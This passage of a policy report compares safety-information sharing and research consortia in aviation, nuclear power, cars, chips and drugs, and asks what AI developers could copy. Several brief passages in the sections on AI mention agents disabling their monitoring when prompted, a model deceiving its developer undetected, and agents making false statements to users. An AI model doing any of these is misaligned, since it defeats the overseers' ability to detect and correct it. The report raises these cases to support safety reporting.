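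Publication alone seems to work well when a technique also saves money or improves the product, and when other companies have the staff to use it. It can't make a careless developer hire those staff or accept a less capable model, and it doesn't let outsiders check a developer's promises about training. Even where publication works, adoption can lag by seven months to a year. Developers can replace their best model in less time than that, so rivals may release one or two more generations without the technique.

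## How aviation, nuclear power and carmakers share safety information

Airlines, nuclear operators and carmakers have permanent organisations that collect safety information from competing companies, analyse it and press the companies to act on it, rather than leaving lessons to spread through papers and job changes. Aviation is a particularly popular model for AI, but these organisations pass on less information than the comparison suggests.

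### Confidential reports from pilots

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, flew into a mountain after its pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other. All 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain. The crew told United, but there was no system for warning other airlines (NASA, 2021).

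In 1975 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, invited people to report hazards. According to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, the FAA received no reports in six months. The airline pilots' union said that the FAA could not receive the reports because it also punishes pilots for breaking its rules. The union suggested NASA, which has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) since April 1976.

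According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, two analysts read each report within five working days, and one of them may telephone the reporter to clarify details. The staff remove anything that could identify people, return the part of the form with the reporter's name as a receipt, and destroy the original. If the report describes a hazard, they send an anonymous alert to whoever can fix it. After one alert in 2023, Los Angeles airport agreed to enlarge and move a painted X, which had met the official standard, so that pilots wouldn't mistake an unused piece of pavement for a taxiway.

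Under the FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021), pilots who report their own mistakes get some protection. The agency may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their licence if the mistake was inadvertent and they reported it to NASA within ten days. The protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or incompetence, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation in the previous five years. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names still attached. The FAA says NASA has never breached the system's confidentiality.

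Monthly reports rose from about 400 early on to 8,841 in 2023. By the end of that year, NASA had received nearly 2.1 million reports and sent 7,436 alerts, about one for every 278 reports. Many of the other reports are useful for research, although fewer than 20% enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*.

NASA can't order anyone to fix a hazard. It also can't tell from the reports how common a hazard is, because people choose what to report. A sudden rise in reports about one airport could mean that the airport has become more dangerous or just that its pilots have heard about the system.

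### Pooled flight data

The Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme (ASIAS), which began in 2007, collects data recorded during ordinary flights as well as reports from airline staff, so it doesn't depend only on people noticing a problem. It combines these with data from the FAA, manufacturers and public sources. According to ASIAS, the nonprofit MITRE Corporation holds the airlines' data in a form that doesn't identify them. The US Transportation Department's inspector general reported that by September 2020 the programme had data from 41 airlines, which the FAA said made up 99% of airline operations (DOT OIG, 2021).

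Another group, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), decides what to do about risks found in the data. The FAA and the industry formed it in 1997. Its members choose safety measures by consensus, and airlines adopt them voluntarily.

The FAA's *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018) describes how the two groups worked together on false warnings from the system that alerts airline pilots when they are flying too close to the ground. Pilots' reports showed that the system sometimes went off when there was no danger, and that pilots were starting to take it less seriously. ASIAS analysts worked out what was causing the false warnings, and CAST developed two measures to reduce them. Reports of false warnings then fell. An airline working alone would have struggled to tell whether the problem lay in its own routes and training or in the warning system.

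The airlines' participation is not entirely voluntary. Each airline can choose how to respond to the risks that CAST and ASIAS identified, but FAA inspectors check whether it has considered them and may watch it more closely if it hasn't.

In 2014, the Commercial Aviation Safety Team adopted its first safety measures based entirely on pooled data, without waiting for an accident or incident, according to the Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing programme. This is probably the programme's most important achievement, because an industry with very few crashes can't learn much from crashes alone.

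### How much credit CAST deserves

CAST is best known for an 83% fall in the risk of dying on an American commercial flight, which the FAA reports for 1998 to 2008. This figure doesn't show that CAST met its goal of an 80% reduction by 2007, because the goal used a different measure.

CAST's original stated goal was to cut the rate of fatal accidents, which the FAA measured per million flight hours. GAO's *Aviation Safety*, a 2000 report by the US Congress's auditors, traces the goal to two government commissions in 1997. The 83% is a fall in fatality risk, which also depends on the share of people on board who die. If ten crashes that killed everyone on board were replaced by ten that killed half, the accident rate would stay the same but the fatality risk would halve. SKYbrary's *CAST Safety Enhancements Plan* describes the original goal as a cut in fatality risk, which makes the target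 and the result look more alike than they were.

The FAA also gives some credit to new aircraft, regulations and other activities. CAST probably did contribute, because it was part of a wider initiative that focused on major causes of fatal accidents. GAO found that the commercial aviation problems the initiative targeted had accounted for over three quarters of that sector's fatal accidents between 1988 and 1997. But CAST covered the whole American industry, so its results can't be compared with those of similar American airlines outside it.

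CAST later aimed to halve the fatality risk between 2010 and 2025. It has since become part of a broader U.S. Aviation Safety Team, which was still using ASIAS data in July 2026, according to VAI (2026), a helicopter industry association.

### Peer review of nuclear plants

In American nuclear power, too, a warning failed to reach the operators who needed it. In September 1977 a valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators misread their instruments and turned off the emergency cooling water, but realised their mistake in time. Engineers at the company that designed the reactor wanted to send plants clearer instructions, but the company didn't. Eighteen months later the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island, which had a reactor from the same company. The operators made the same mistake, and about half of the core melted.

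The owners of American nuclear plants set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. Plants report unusual events to INPO, whose engineers look for ones that could happen elsewhere. The engineers send recommendations to every plant, and INPO's inspectors later check whether each plant has acted on them.

Many of the inspectors are experienced staff on loan from other plants. They interview workers, watch them do their jobs and compare what they see with best practice elsewhere. Around 2011, an inspection took five to six weeks, and INPO visited each of 66 sites every 24 months, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report*. The team reports its findings to the utility's chief executive, and INPO rates the plant from 1, the best, to 5.

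INPO keeps the ratings from the public, but it has used them to embarrass executives in front of one another. At an annual meeting, its president showed the chief executives how every company's plants had done. A poor rating can also raise a utility's insurance premiums, because Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, a mutual insurer the utilities own, takes the ratings into account. The insurer also requires the utilities to belong to INPO. This arrangement is quite close to Trout's proposal for AI developers, except that the nuclear insurer relies on another organisation to judge safety.

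Rees, in *Hostages of Each Other*, calls this "communitarian regulation", in which companies hold one another to shared standards. He considers it a surprising success. His well over a hundred interviews are valuable because so little about INPO is public. But interviews can't separate INPO's influence from that of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal regulator, which also became stricter after Three Mile Island. Outsiders can't check whether INPO's ratings predict trouble, because the ratings are secret.

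The history of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania suggests that INPO needed the regulator. INPO criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. In March 1987 the regulator shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then told the operating company's directors how bad its management was, and the company's top executives soon left.

After the 1986 Chernobyl disaster, the world's nuclear operators founded a similar body, the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO), in 1989. It circulates reports of events and sends teams from other plants to review its members. Because WANO's members are in many countries, no single regulator backs it, and its influence on a reluctant member depends heavily on that member's government.

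### Crash data from carmakers

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the American car safety agency, took an interest in aviation's methods. In 2016 it posted the FAA's summary of them, *Key Federal Aviation Administration Safety Programs* (2016), on its website. In 2018 the agency and several carmakers started the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS). MITRE runs PARTS and also handles the data side of ASIAS.

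PARTS measures how well safety features work on real roads. Each carmaker tells MITRE which of its cars have a feature such as automatic emergency braking, and MITRE matches this information with police crash reports supplied by states. To allow for differences in how much people drive, it compares crashes that the feature could have prevented with crashes that it couldn't. Suppose cars without automatic braking hit the car in front 100 times for every 100 times that another car hits them from behind, while cars with it hit the car in front 51 times for every 100. Automatic braking would then have prevented about 49% of crashes into the car in front.

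The first large study, in 2022, found this using data on 47 million vehicles from eight manufacturers. A later study found that the braking systems were improving. The reduction rose from 46% for the 2015–2017 model years to 52% for 2021–2023.

The published results combine the manufacturers' data, so buyers can't use them to choose between brands. A carmaker learns that automatic braking is worth fitting, but it doesn't receive a rival's braking software and still has to develop its own system or buy one from a supplier.

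### What makes companies take part

Companies share the most safety information when an accident at one hurts them all, as Three Mile Island hurt the nuclear industry. A plane crash may likewise scare passengers away from every airline, but someone who reads about a crash in a Toyota is unlikely to give up on a Honda. This may help explain why PARTS, the carmakers' data-sharing partnership, asks less of its members than INPO, the nuclear industry's safety organization. PARTS collects data from carmakers but doesn't send one company's engineers to inspect another's factory, as INPO does with nuclear plants.

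The two older industries also each have a strong regulator. Morse, in *BP Deepwater Horizon*, draws this lesson for railways from the national commission that investigated the 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico. The commission, which titled its chapter on the oil industry "Safety is not proprietary", wanted the industry to create its own version of INPO. Morse stresses that the commission meant this to supplement government regulation.

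The oil industry shows how hard INPO is to copy. Oil & Gas Journal pointed out that oil companies use more varied technology than nuclear plants do, worry about exposing proprietary information, and face more serious antitrust concerns when their executives act together. Most American nuclear utilities had local monopolies when INPO began, so an engineer who inspected another company's plant wasn't helping a competitor win customers.

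People also need protection before they will report their own mistakes. Early aviation reporting is good evidence for this, because pilots who wouldn't write to the FAA did write to NASA. But AOPA says that a senior FAA official also insisted on a strong promise of immunity, so sending reports to NASA may not be the only reason pilots came forward.

### When companies have a warning and don't act

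Sharing information doesn't ensure that anyone will use it. On 29 January 2025, an army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board. The NTSB's *Systemic Failures Led to Midair Collision Over Potomac River in Washington* (2026) attributes the collision to systemic failures by the FAA and the army that occurred despite data showing repeated close encounters.

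Homendy (2026), in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision*, describes how much safety information was available before the collision. Homendy chairs the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. Airline pilots filed 85 reports of close calls with helicopters near the airport between February 2020 and October 2024. Radar data showed that helicopters on two nearby routes came within 500 feet of airliners more than five times a month. After a near miss in 2013, a group of air traffic controllers repeatedly proposed moving or closing one route. They also asked the FAA to mark danger spots on the helicopter chart, but the agency refused, partly because it used the term "hotspots" only for places on the ground.

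Some of the people who could have acted never received the information. The army didn't take part in ASIAS, and the airline, which did, had no access to the radar-based data on close encounters. Helicopters often set off airliners' collision warnings without the helicopters' operators knowing. One operator changed its procedures when it found out. The NTSB chair's account includes a recommendation that the FAA promptly notify everyone involved in such events.

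The weaknesses were already partly known in 2021, when the Transportation Department's inspector general found that the FAA's ASIAS data-sharing program lacked a robust way to decide which analyses to do first, and that FAA inspectors couldn't see national trends that would have helped them.

In the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, the missing information was about the product's design. Boeing had added software that could push the aircraft's nose down in response to a single faulty sensor, and left it out of the pilots' manual. A Lion Air 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people. The previous day, another crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed safely, but their report omitted important details. In November an American captain complained to ASRS that the manual was badly inadequate. In December the FAA estimated that the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes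 over its lifetime without a fix, but it let the planes keep flying while Boeing worked on one. In March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed, killing 157 people.

Pilots can report that an aircraft behaved strangely, but they can't report a flaw in software they don't know exists. Finding the cause may take design information that only the manufacturer has.

At Fukushima, the operator had the crucial information itself. In 2008, staff at Tokyo Electric Power calculated that a tsunami of up to 15.7 metres could reach the site, far more than the 5.7 metres the plant could withstand. The company asked for further study instead of building defences, and told the regulator about the estimate only four days before the tsunami of March 2011. The company belonged to WANO, but WANO's reviews at the time were mostly about how well staff ran a plant, with little attention to whether its design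 could survive a natural disaster.

After the terrorist attacks of September 2001, the United States made nuclear plants prepare to lose large parts of their equipment at once. American officials explained these measures to Japan's regulator, which didn't pass them on to plant operators. A Japanese parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the Fukushima accident might have been preventable if the regulator had shared the measures and the plant's operator had acted on them. The World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) later broadened its reviews to cover severe accidents and some aspects of design.

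### What would carry over to AI

These schemes mainly share incidents, practices and measurements. The Singapore Consensus cites Boeing and Airbus as rivals who collaborate on safety, but they don't give each other their flight-control designs. Companies have sometimes shared designs without such a scheme, as Volvo did with its seatbelt.

| Scheme | What it shares | Closest equivalent for AI |
|---|---|---|
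| ASRS | People's accounts of mistakes and hazards | Confidential reports from developers' staff |
| ASIAS | Data from ordinary flights | Records of how AI agents behave in normal use |
| INPO and WANO | Events, and expert judgements of how a plant is run | Reviews of how a developer trains and monitors its models |
| PARTS | Measured effects of common safety features | Measured effects of common safeguards |

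Every developer could learn from an ASRS-style alert that a certain kind of prompt makes agents disable their monitoring, but the alert wouldn't include a training method to prevent this. The aviation precedent is therefore good support for exchanging incident reports but weak support for pooling alignment techniques.

PARTS may be the most useful precedent for sharing alignment techniques. Developers could tell a neutral organisation which of their models had a certain kind of safety training and let it compare how often those models misbehaved. They would learn whether the approach generally works without revealing how they carry it out. This would be harder than comparing braking systems, which all do much the same job, because two companies' "safety training" may have little in common.

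A review like INPO's could catch mistakes in how a company carries out its own rules. For example, when Anthropic accidentally exposed chains of thought to training rewards, an experienced visitor might well have asked to see a random sample of the training data, which could have revealed the mistake. But the visitor would also learn a lot about how Anthropic trains its models. INPO's reviewers came from utilities in other regions, whereas a reviewer with comparable experience in AI would probably work for a direct competitor. Retired staff or a government institute could do the reviews instead, but their knowledge would soon be out of date unless they trained models themselves.

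AI failures are also harder to recognise. A crashed aircraft or a stuck valve is usually obvious, and radar can measure a near miss in feet. If a model successfully deceives its developer, nobody knows there is anything to report. Even measurable near misses need an agreed definition. Before the Washington collision, FAA software had flagged hundreds of risky events around the airport, but the agency's reviewers classified none as a near collision. The NTSB findings led to a call for an objective definition of when aircraft come too close. AI developers would have to define much less tangible events, such as when an agent's false statement to its user counts as an attempt to deceive.

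Protection for people who report safety problems would also have to take a different form. Pilots value immunity because the FAA can suspend their licences. AI researchers don't need a licence, and are more likely to worry that their employer will fire or sue them for revealing secrets. A regulator's promise not to punish them would do little to prevent that.

No American AI regulator has the FAA's power to decide whether a product can enter service. A government institute could receive reports as NASA does, but companies could ignore its warnings unless the institute had a strong regulator behind it. A shared reputation might partly make up for this, but several AI developers advertise their models as safer than their competitors'. Airlines rarely do this, perhaps because it would remind passengers of the danger.

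AI developers would also need to work much faster. INPO's two-year inspection cycle suits power plants that run for decades, but a developer that replaces its best model every six months would release about four models between inspections. Reviewers would do better to study the procedures a company uses for every model, and leave newly discovered faults to a system that can send out warnings within days.

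## Research consortia in semiconductors and pharmaceuticals

Airlines and carmakers mostly pool records of what has gone wrong. Chipmakers and drug companies have paid for new research together, so their consortia are a closer precedent for joint work on alignment techniques.

### SEMATECH

In the early 1980s Japanese companies rapidly gained share of the world chip market, and the US Department of Defense began to worry about depending on foreign suppliers. In August 1987, three years after Congress loosened antitrust limits on joint research, a group of American chipmakers set up SEMATECH (from "semiconductor manufacturing technology") to improve how they made chips. Its 14 early members included Intel, IBM, Motorola and Texas Instruments. The Department of Defense paid almost half of SEMATECH's budget of roughly $200 million a year.

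According to Irwin and Klenow's *High-tech R&D subsidies* (1996), the members covered the rest by each paying 1% of their chip sales, with a minimum of $1 million and a maximum of $15 million. A company with sales of $20 million therefore paid 5%, while one with sales of $5 billion paid only 0.3%. Small companies such as Cypress Semiconductor said they couldn't afford the dues or spare their best engineers. Members also lent SEMATECH about 220 of its 400 technical staff, who worked at its site in Austin, Texas, for 6 to 30 months. SEMATECH didn't design or sell chips. Members could do any research they liked on their own, and could leave with two years' notice.

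At first SEMATECH worked on manufacturing processes. It bought machines, experimented with them and told its members what it learned. One early goal was to narrow the lines etched onto chips from 0.80 to 0.25 microns, so that more circuits would fit.

This knowledge was awkward to share because the members competed on it. A chipmaker that ruins fewer chips on the same machines has lower costs than its rivals. Irwin and Klenow's *Sematech* (1996) summarises their earlier estimate that most of what a firm learns from making chips stays inside the firm. But all the members bought machines from outside suppliers, so each gained if those suppliers improved.

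SEMATECH therefore shifted towards working with the suppliers. Its spending on projects with equipment makers rose from less than $30 million in 1989 to about $130 million in 1991, more than half of that year's budget. It also developed standards for how machines connect and tested new machines for use in members' factories, according to *Models for an Ultraviolet-C Research and Development Consortium*. About 80% of its research money went to projects meant to produce usable results within one to three years.

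Some members disliked the change. LSI Logic and Micron announced in January 1992 that they were leaving, and Harris followed a year later. They complained that SEMATECH was giving grants to equipment companies when it should have been developing processes for more advanced chips. Rivals could agree more easily on equipment, but these three companies had joined to do more ambitious work.

SEMATECH also tried to stop outsiders from benefiting for free. An equipment maker that developed a machine with the consortium's help couldn't sell it to non-members for a year. Equipment makers hated this rule because they wanted as many customers as possible, and SEMATECH suspended it in late 1991. Members kept the right to buy new machines six to nine months before anyone else. SEMATECH also dropped a rule that had kept its knowledge exclusive to members for two years.

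### What happened to members' research spending

Irwin and Klenow estimated SEMATECH's effect on research by comparing members with other American semiconductor companies. Their sample covered 71 firms, including six of the members, from 1970 to 1993. Before 1988, the members spent an average of 10.5% of sales on research and the other firms spent 7.4%. Afterwards, the averages were 11.4% and 11.3%.

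Members' spending had risen much less than non-members', but the non-members of the 1990s were partly different companies from those of the 1970s. Irwin and Klenow therefore controlled for each firm's usual level of spending, its spending the year before, its age, and changes that affected the whole industry in a given year. They concluded that membership lowered research spending by between 1% and 1.8% of sales. A reduction of 1.4% came to about $300 million a year across all members. The spending figures include members' dues, so members cut their own research by more than they paid in dues.

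That could be good news. If 14 companies had each been testing the same machine, SEMATECH could test it once and save them all the trouble. Irwin and Klenow favour this explanation, and their model shows how large the savings were. If the members were all the same size, each would pay 1% of its sales, and the subsidy would double the total, so the joint research would cost 28% of one member's sales. If a dollar of joint research was worth θ dollars of a member's own research, each member could spend

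28θ − 1

percent of its sales less, after paying its dues, and know just as much as before. A saving of 1.4% means that θ was about 0.09. A dollar of joint research would then have replaced about 9 cents of research at each member, or $1.20 across all 14.

The less favorable explanation is that the members were putting in less effort. A company may close its own project because it expects the consortium to solve the problem, and if the consortium's solution is worse than its own would have been, the company ends up knowing less. The spillover models described earlier also predict that firms that plan research together will do less of it when little of each firm's work would otherwise have reached the others.

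Productivity data could help distinguish these explanations. If the members had merely stopped duplicating work, their productivity should have kept growing as fast as before, but if they had learned less, its growth should eventually have slowed. Irwin and Klenow found that productivity varied too much from year to year to tell which had happened. They also asked all 14 current and former members how their research spending had changed. Of the five that answered, three said the total hadn't changed, and two said SEMATECH had made their research more efficient, so they could spend less.

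Flamm and Wang (2003), in *SEMATECH Revisited*, obtained some of the original data and couldn't reproduce many of the published results. One estimate, printed as a fall of about 1 percentage point, was actually a fall of 0.01 points. Another, which gave larger firms more weight, held up at about 1.5 points. The comparison group was also a poor match. All six SEMATECH members in the sample made a broad range of chips, but only five of the other 65 firms did, and a dozen weren't directly involved in making chips.

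Flamm and Wang added 46 firms and extended the data to 1998. Their results still suggested that SEMATECH members spent somewhat less on R&D, but the margins of error were large, so the $300 million figure is much less certain than it looks. They also stress that lower spending can't show what kind of research SEMATECH did or whether it deserved a subsidy.

Joint research can even lead members to do more research of their own, if it removes an obstacle each would otherwise face alone. Suppose two companies each need to spend 6 on the same preliminary work and 4 on their own project to earn 8. Neither will start, because the total cost is 10. If they split the preliminary work, each spends only 7, so both go ahead. A shared set of realistic tests might similarly lead companies to start alignment research that none currently finds worthwhile.

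Perhaps the best evidence that SEMATECH was useful is that its members kept paying dues after federal funding ended in 1996, and contributed more than before. The dues were voluntary, so members presumably thought they were worth the money, though we can't infer from this how much the public gained. SEMATECH later admitted foreign companies and lasted until 2015, when a public university in New York absorbed it after a long decline.

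### The SNP Consortium

In the 1990s large drug companies paid to put genetic data in the public domain, mainly to protect themselves. *The commercial roots of the genomic commons* (Sturdy, 2025) describes how new biotechnology companies had begun to patent fragments of human genes in bulk. By early 1994 two of them had filed claims on about 50,000 sequences, often without knowing what the genes did. Drug companies feared they would have to negotiate with the owners of many such patents before they could sell a medicine.

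SmithKline Beecham made a $125 million deal for exclusive access to one company's gene sequences, while Merck gave an initial $10 million to university researchers to find the same kind of sequences and publish them so that nobody could own them. Alan Williamson, who designed the project at Merck, argued that such research tools were generally "pre-competitive" for drug companies.

The next dispute was about single nucleotide polymorphisms, or SNPs, places where people's DNA commonly differs by one letter. Researchers use them as markers to find genes involved in disease. In 1997 Abbott Laboratories said it would invest up to $45 million in a company that was building private SNP databases and planned to patent the useful SNPs. Thirteen drug and technology companies then joined public and charitable funders in the SNP Consortium, which began work in 1999.

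The consortium received over $50 million, mostly from companies, according to *Openness as infrastructure*. It aimed to find 300,000 markers in two years. It had released 1.4 million by the end of 2001 and eventually released 1.8 million. *The evolution of comparative genomics* points out that the Human Genome Project had sped up in the meantime, so the consortium deserves only part of the credit for beating its target. But it achieved its commercial purpose. Sturdy reports that by 2005 even the most confident companies selling private SNP data had decided they might as well publish it.

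Whether research is precompetitive depends on what a company sells. A map of genetic markers was an input for Merck, which sold medicines, but the whole product for a company that sold access to it. Similarly, OpenAI or Google DeepMind could give away a set of safety tests and continue selling models, while a start-up that sells safety tests would lose its business.

### Research without patents

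The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), a charity that began in 2003, does research that is a step closer to a finished drug. It works out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins involved in disease, which drug designers use to find molecules that fit a protein and change what it does. The SGC also makes chemical probes, molecules that block a particular protein so that researchers can see what happens without it. It publishes everything and takes out no patents.

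In a 2010 presentation, the Structural Genomics Consortium said this openness ends when drug development begins. Researchers make probes and use them to explore a protein's role publicly, without patents or restrictions. Companies then privately develop their own drugs, which involves improving the molecule, checking that it isn't toxic and testing it on patients.

Drug companies help fund the Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC) even though anyone can use its results. According to the SGC's *FAQ for Non-Scientists*, a company that gives €5 million can, in return, nominate proteins to study, work on joint probe projects, choose a board member and place its own scientists in the SGC's laboratories. Nine drug companies, including Pfizer, Bayer and Takeda, were members during the 2020–2025 phase.

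This influence can be worth the membership fee. If the SGC produced €50 million of research and 10% of it happened to suit a company's plans, the company would get €5 million of value without joining. If membership let it raise the useful share to 25%, it would get €12.5 million. The extra €7.5 million is more than the fee, so the company would join, even though its competitors could use every result. Aled Edwards, who runs the SGC, similarly told SciBX (2014) that a dollar spent there bought at least ten dollars of research.

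By 2013 the SGC had released 1,195 protein structures, 17 probes and other chemical tools, and 98 antibodies, according to *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*.

The SGC's best-known probe, JQ1, shows how quickly others can build on such work. Lee (2015), in *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way to Accelerate Drug Discovery*, recounts that scientists at the drug company GSK suggested a connection between a family of proteins and a rare, incurable cancer. Within 11 months, the SGC and its collaborators had designed and made a molecule that blocked one of the proteins, and had shown that it could kill cells taken from patients. Within another six months, researchers using JQ1 and similar probes from GSK and Pfizer had linked the proteins to leukaemia, heart disease and HIV. GSK registered the first clinical trial of a drug targeting these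 proteins 16 months after the original publication. By early 2015 there were 12 such trials, nine of them sponsored by small companies.

Lee worked for the SGC and chose one of its greatest successes as an example. Companies were already interested in these proteins, so some of the trials would probably have happened without JQ1. A fair test would compare the proteins the SGC worked on with similar ones it could have chosen but didn't.

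RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium*, which the consortium commissioned, used several methods and relied heavily on the views of people involved with the consortium. They thought its research was reliable and easy to reproduce, and companies liked being able to explore risky new areas without bearing the whole cost. The study is good evidence of why companies joined, but much weaker evidence that patients got drugs sooner.

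### The Accelerating Medicines Partnership

The US National Institutes of Health started the Accelerating Medicines Partnership in 2014 with ten drug companies and several charities to look for the biological causes of particular diseases. The partnership began with about $230 million over five years, roughly half of it from industry, for work on Alzheimer's disease, type 2 diabetes, rheumatoid arthritis, and lupus. It later added other diseases, including Parkinson's.

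The companies help plan the research and agree to make the data public. They also agree not to use the discoveries in their own drug programmes before publication, so paying for the work doesn't give them a head start. After publication, the companies compete to turn the results into drugs. The Alzheimer's project, for example, publishes a list of hundreds of genes and proteins that a drug might act on, with the evidence for each. The list is an early result, and most entries will probably never lead to a drug.

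### Which alignment work is similar

The members of these consortia shared things they all needed to develop a product. None of the consortia asked them to share a finished chip design or a new drug. The comparisons with alignment in the last column are approximate.

| Consortium | What members shared | What they kept | Similar alignment work |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEMATECH | Tests of machines, standards, better suppliers | Chip designs and much production know-how | Test environments and monitoring software |
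| SNP Consortium | A map of genetic markers | Drugs that made use of the map | A catalogue of faults in public models |
| SGC | Protein structures and chemical probes | Drug candidates | Methods demonstrated on public models |
| Accelerating Medicines Partnership | Patient data and possible drug targets | Drug programmes | Evidence about which faults matter most |

SEMATECH's move towards suppliers may be the most useful idea for AI. Developers already pay outside companies for human ratings and for simulated workplaces for training agents. A consortium could pay the companies that make these workplaces to build better safety tests into them. Every developer that bought a simulated workplace would get the tests without revealing how it trained its models.

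The chip industry also agreed on what its research should aim for. *Technology Roadmaps for Compound Semiconductors* describes a joint roadmap of the industry's technical needs, which left participants free to develop their own solutions. AI developers could write a similar roadmap for safety. It might list, for instance, the checks they will need before agents can work unsupervised for a week, and each company or consortium could choose which to work on.

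A training recipe that a developer has adapted to its best model is more like a drug than a probe. For techniques that fall between the two, the comparison with pharmaceuticals is weaker. A drug usually takes about ten years to get from an early idea to patients, so a company gives away little by publishing the idea, whereas direct preference optimisation reached a commercial model within months. Drug companies can also share early research because a patent will protect the drug they make from it. AI developers protect their training methods mainly by keeping them secret, so they have more to lose by publishing.

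Drug companies paid for the SNP map partly because someone else was about to own it and could charge them for access. Frontier AI developers lack this motive because nobody is threatening to charge them for access to basic alignment research. They might gain it if one company came to control the safety tests that regulators or customers required.

### What an alignment consortium would need

Members of an alignment consortium would have to make a minimum contribution. Irwin and Klenow point out that without one, each company would pay almost nothing and rely on the others. A fixed share of revenue would be simple, but a flat minimum like SEMATECH's $1 million can keep out small companies. If a careless start-up could cause a disaster, the other members would be better off letting it join for free.

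Contributions of money and staff are also easier to check than those of existing techniques, since anyone can see whether a company has paid its dues. The consortium would own its new research from the start, so it wouldn't have to persuade a member to give up a secret.

The consortium would also need computing power. Experiments on small models take little, but they can't show whether people can supervise a system more capable than themselves. Members could contribute chips in place of part of their dues. If five companies with 500,000 chips each lent 1% of them, the consortium would have 25,000, more than the roughly 16,000 Meta used to train its largest Llama 3 model. The consortium could then train its own models. Members could test a method on larger models of their own and report only whether it worked.

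Staff on loan would be at least as important as the chips. SEMATECH's members told government auditors that its technology spread most easily from person to person. Because the engineers on loan worked in Austin on SEMATECH's own projects, they could learn from one another without entering a rival's factory. An alignment consortium could do the same with a separate site. But a 30-month loan would be far too long, since a researcher's old job might no longer exist at the end of it. Six months might be about right. A company could also send its weakest people. The consortium could discourage this by choosing from several candidates, or by letting members lead projects only if they sent experienced researchers.

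The consortium would have to decide what to do about companies that use its research without contributing. SEMATECH's one-year restriction on sales would work badly for safety techniques, because a developer could release two generations of unsafe models while it waited for access. The SGC's approach suits safety better, since everyone gets the results but only those who pay choose what to study. A member that mostly wanted to improve its products could abuse that influence, so independent safety researchers should have some of the votes.

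The consortium could still ask companies that don't pay to report their results. Under the *SGC Open Science Trust Agreement*, the Structural Genomics Consortium gives research materials to scientists who agree to act as trustees of them, as part of its effort to keep the materials and the resulting research free of patents. An alignment consortium could similarly give its test models and code to any developer that promised to report what happened when it used them, including when a method failed. It couldn't easily enforce this promise once the code was public, but it could refuse to help companies that broke it, which would give companies that needed its know-how a good reason to comply.

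## Patent pledges and open licences for safety inventions

A company can also give away a safety invention without forming a consortium. The best-known example is the three-point seatbelt, which Volvo introduced in 1959 and let its competitors use.

Volvo had hired Nils Bohlin, who had worked on ejection seats at the aircraft maker Saab, to find something better than the diagonal belts of the time. Their buckle sat at rib height, where it could injure internal organs. Bohlin's belt held both the chest and the hips, and people could fasten it with one hand.

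Patent records show that Volvo treated the belt as its property. The German patent office's *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted* dates the Swedish application to 29 August 1958. Volvo also applied in Germany and the United States, and received its American patent in 1962. According to the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention*, the office doubted that the belt was new, because another kind of three-point belt already existed.

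It is harder to establish what Volvo promised. In January 2009, Volvo Cars wrote that it had "immediately" made the patent available to all carmakers. *Volvo's three-point safety belt turns 50*, also from Volvo Cars, calls it an "open patent" that anyone could use for free. But the January account doesn't quote a licence from 1959, or explain whether a carmaker had to ask first or give anything in return. Nobody seems to dispute that Volvo let others use the belt, but the details come from Volvo itself, which has advertised its generosity ever since.

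Volvo's accounts also disagree about how quickly the belt spread. On a page about seatbelt myths, Volvo Cars claims that it was "very soon" in virtually every car, but according to the anniversary article, most customers and the rest of the industry took years to accept it. The slower version is more believable, because Vattenfall, a Swedish power company that had developed a diagonal belt for its own drivers, says the diagonal type remained standard in Sweden and several other European countries until the mid-1960s. Even Volvo's home market took years to switch to a better design that was free to use.

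Putting seat belts in cars didn't make people wear them. Germany required belts in new cars from 1974 and required people to wear them from 1976, but only about 60% did. In August 1984 the government introduced a fine of 40 marks, and the German Patent and Trade Mark Office (DPMA) reports that the rate rose to over 90%. The fine increased belt use without any change to the belt or its patent. A free licence removes only two of the obstacles to adoption, the fee and the threat of a lawsuit.

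### Tesla and the Open COVID Pledge

More recent pledges have written terms. In June 2014 Elon Musk announced that Tesla would not sue anyone who used its patents "in good faith". He argued that Tesla's real competition was petrol cars, not the few electric cars that other companies made, so Tesla would benefit if the electric market grew.

Tesla later defined good faith narrowly. A company loses protection if it asserts any intellectual property right against Tesla, asserts a patent against anyone else over electric vehicle technology, challenges a Tesla patent, or sells a knock-off of a Tesla product. The pledge is therefore more like a trade than a gift. A start-up with no patents gives up almost nothing by accepting it, while a large carmaker gives up the right to sue Tesla over thousands of inventions.

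Users of Tesla's patents don't have to register, so nobody can count them, and few carmakers have said they relied on the pledge. Tesla's charging connector spread much more visibly. Tesla published the design in November 2022, Ford announced in May 2023 that it would adopt it, and most other carmakers in North America soon followed. But these carmakers also got access to Tesla's charging stations, which was probably worth far more than permission to use the design.

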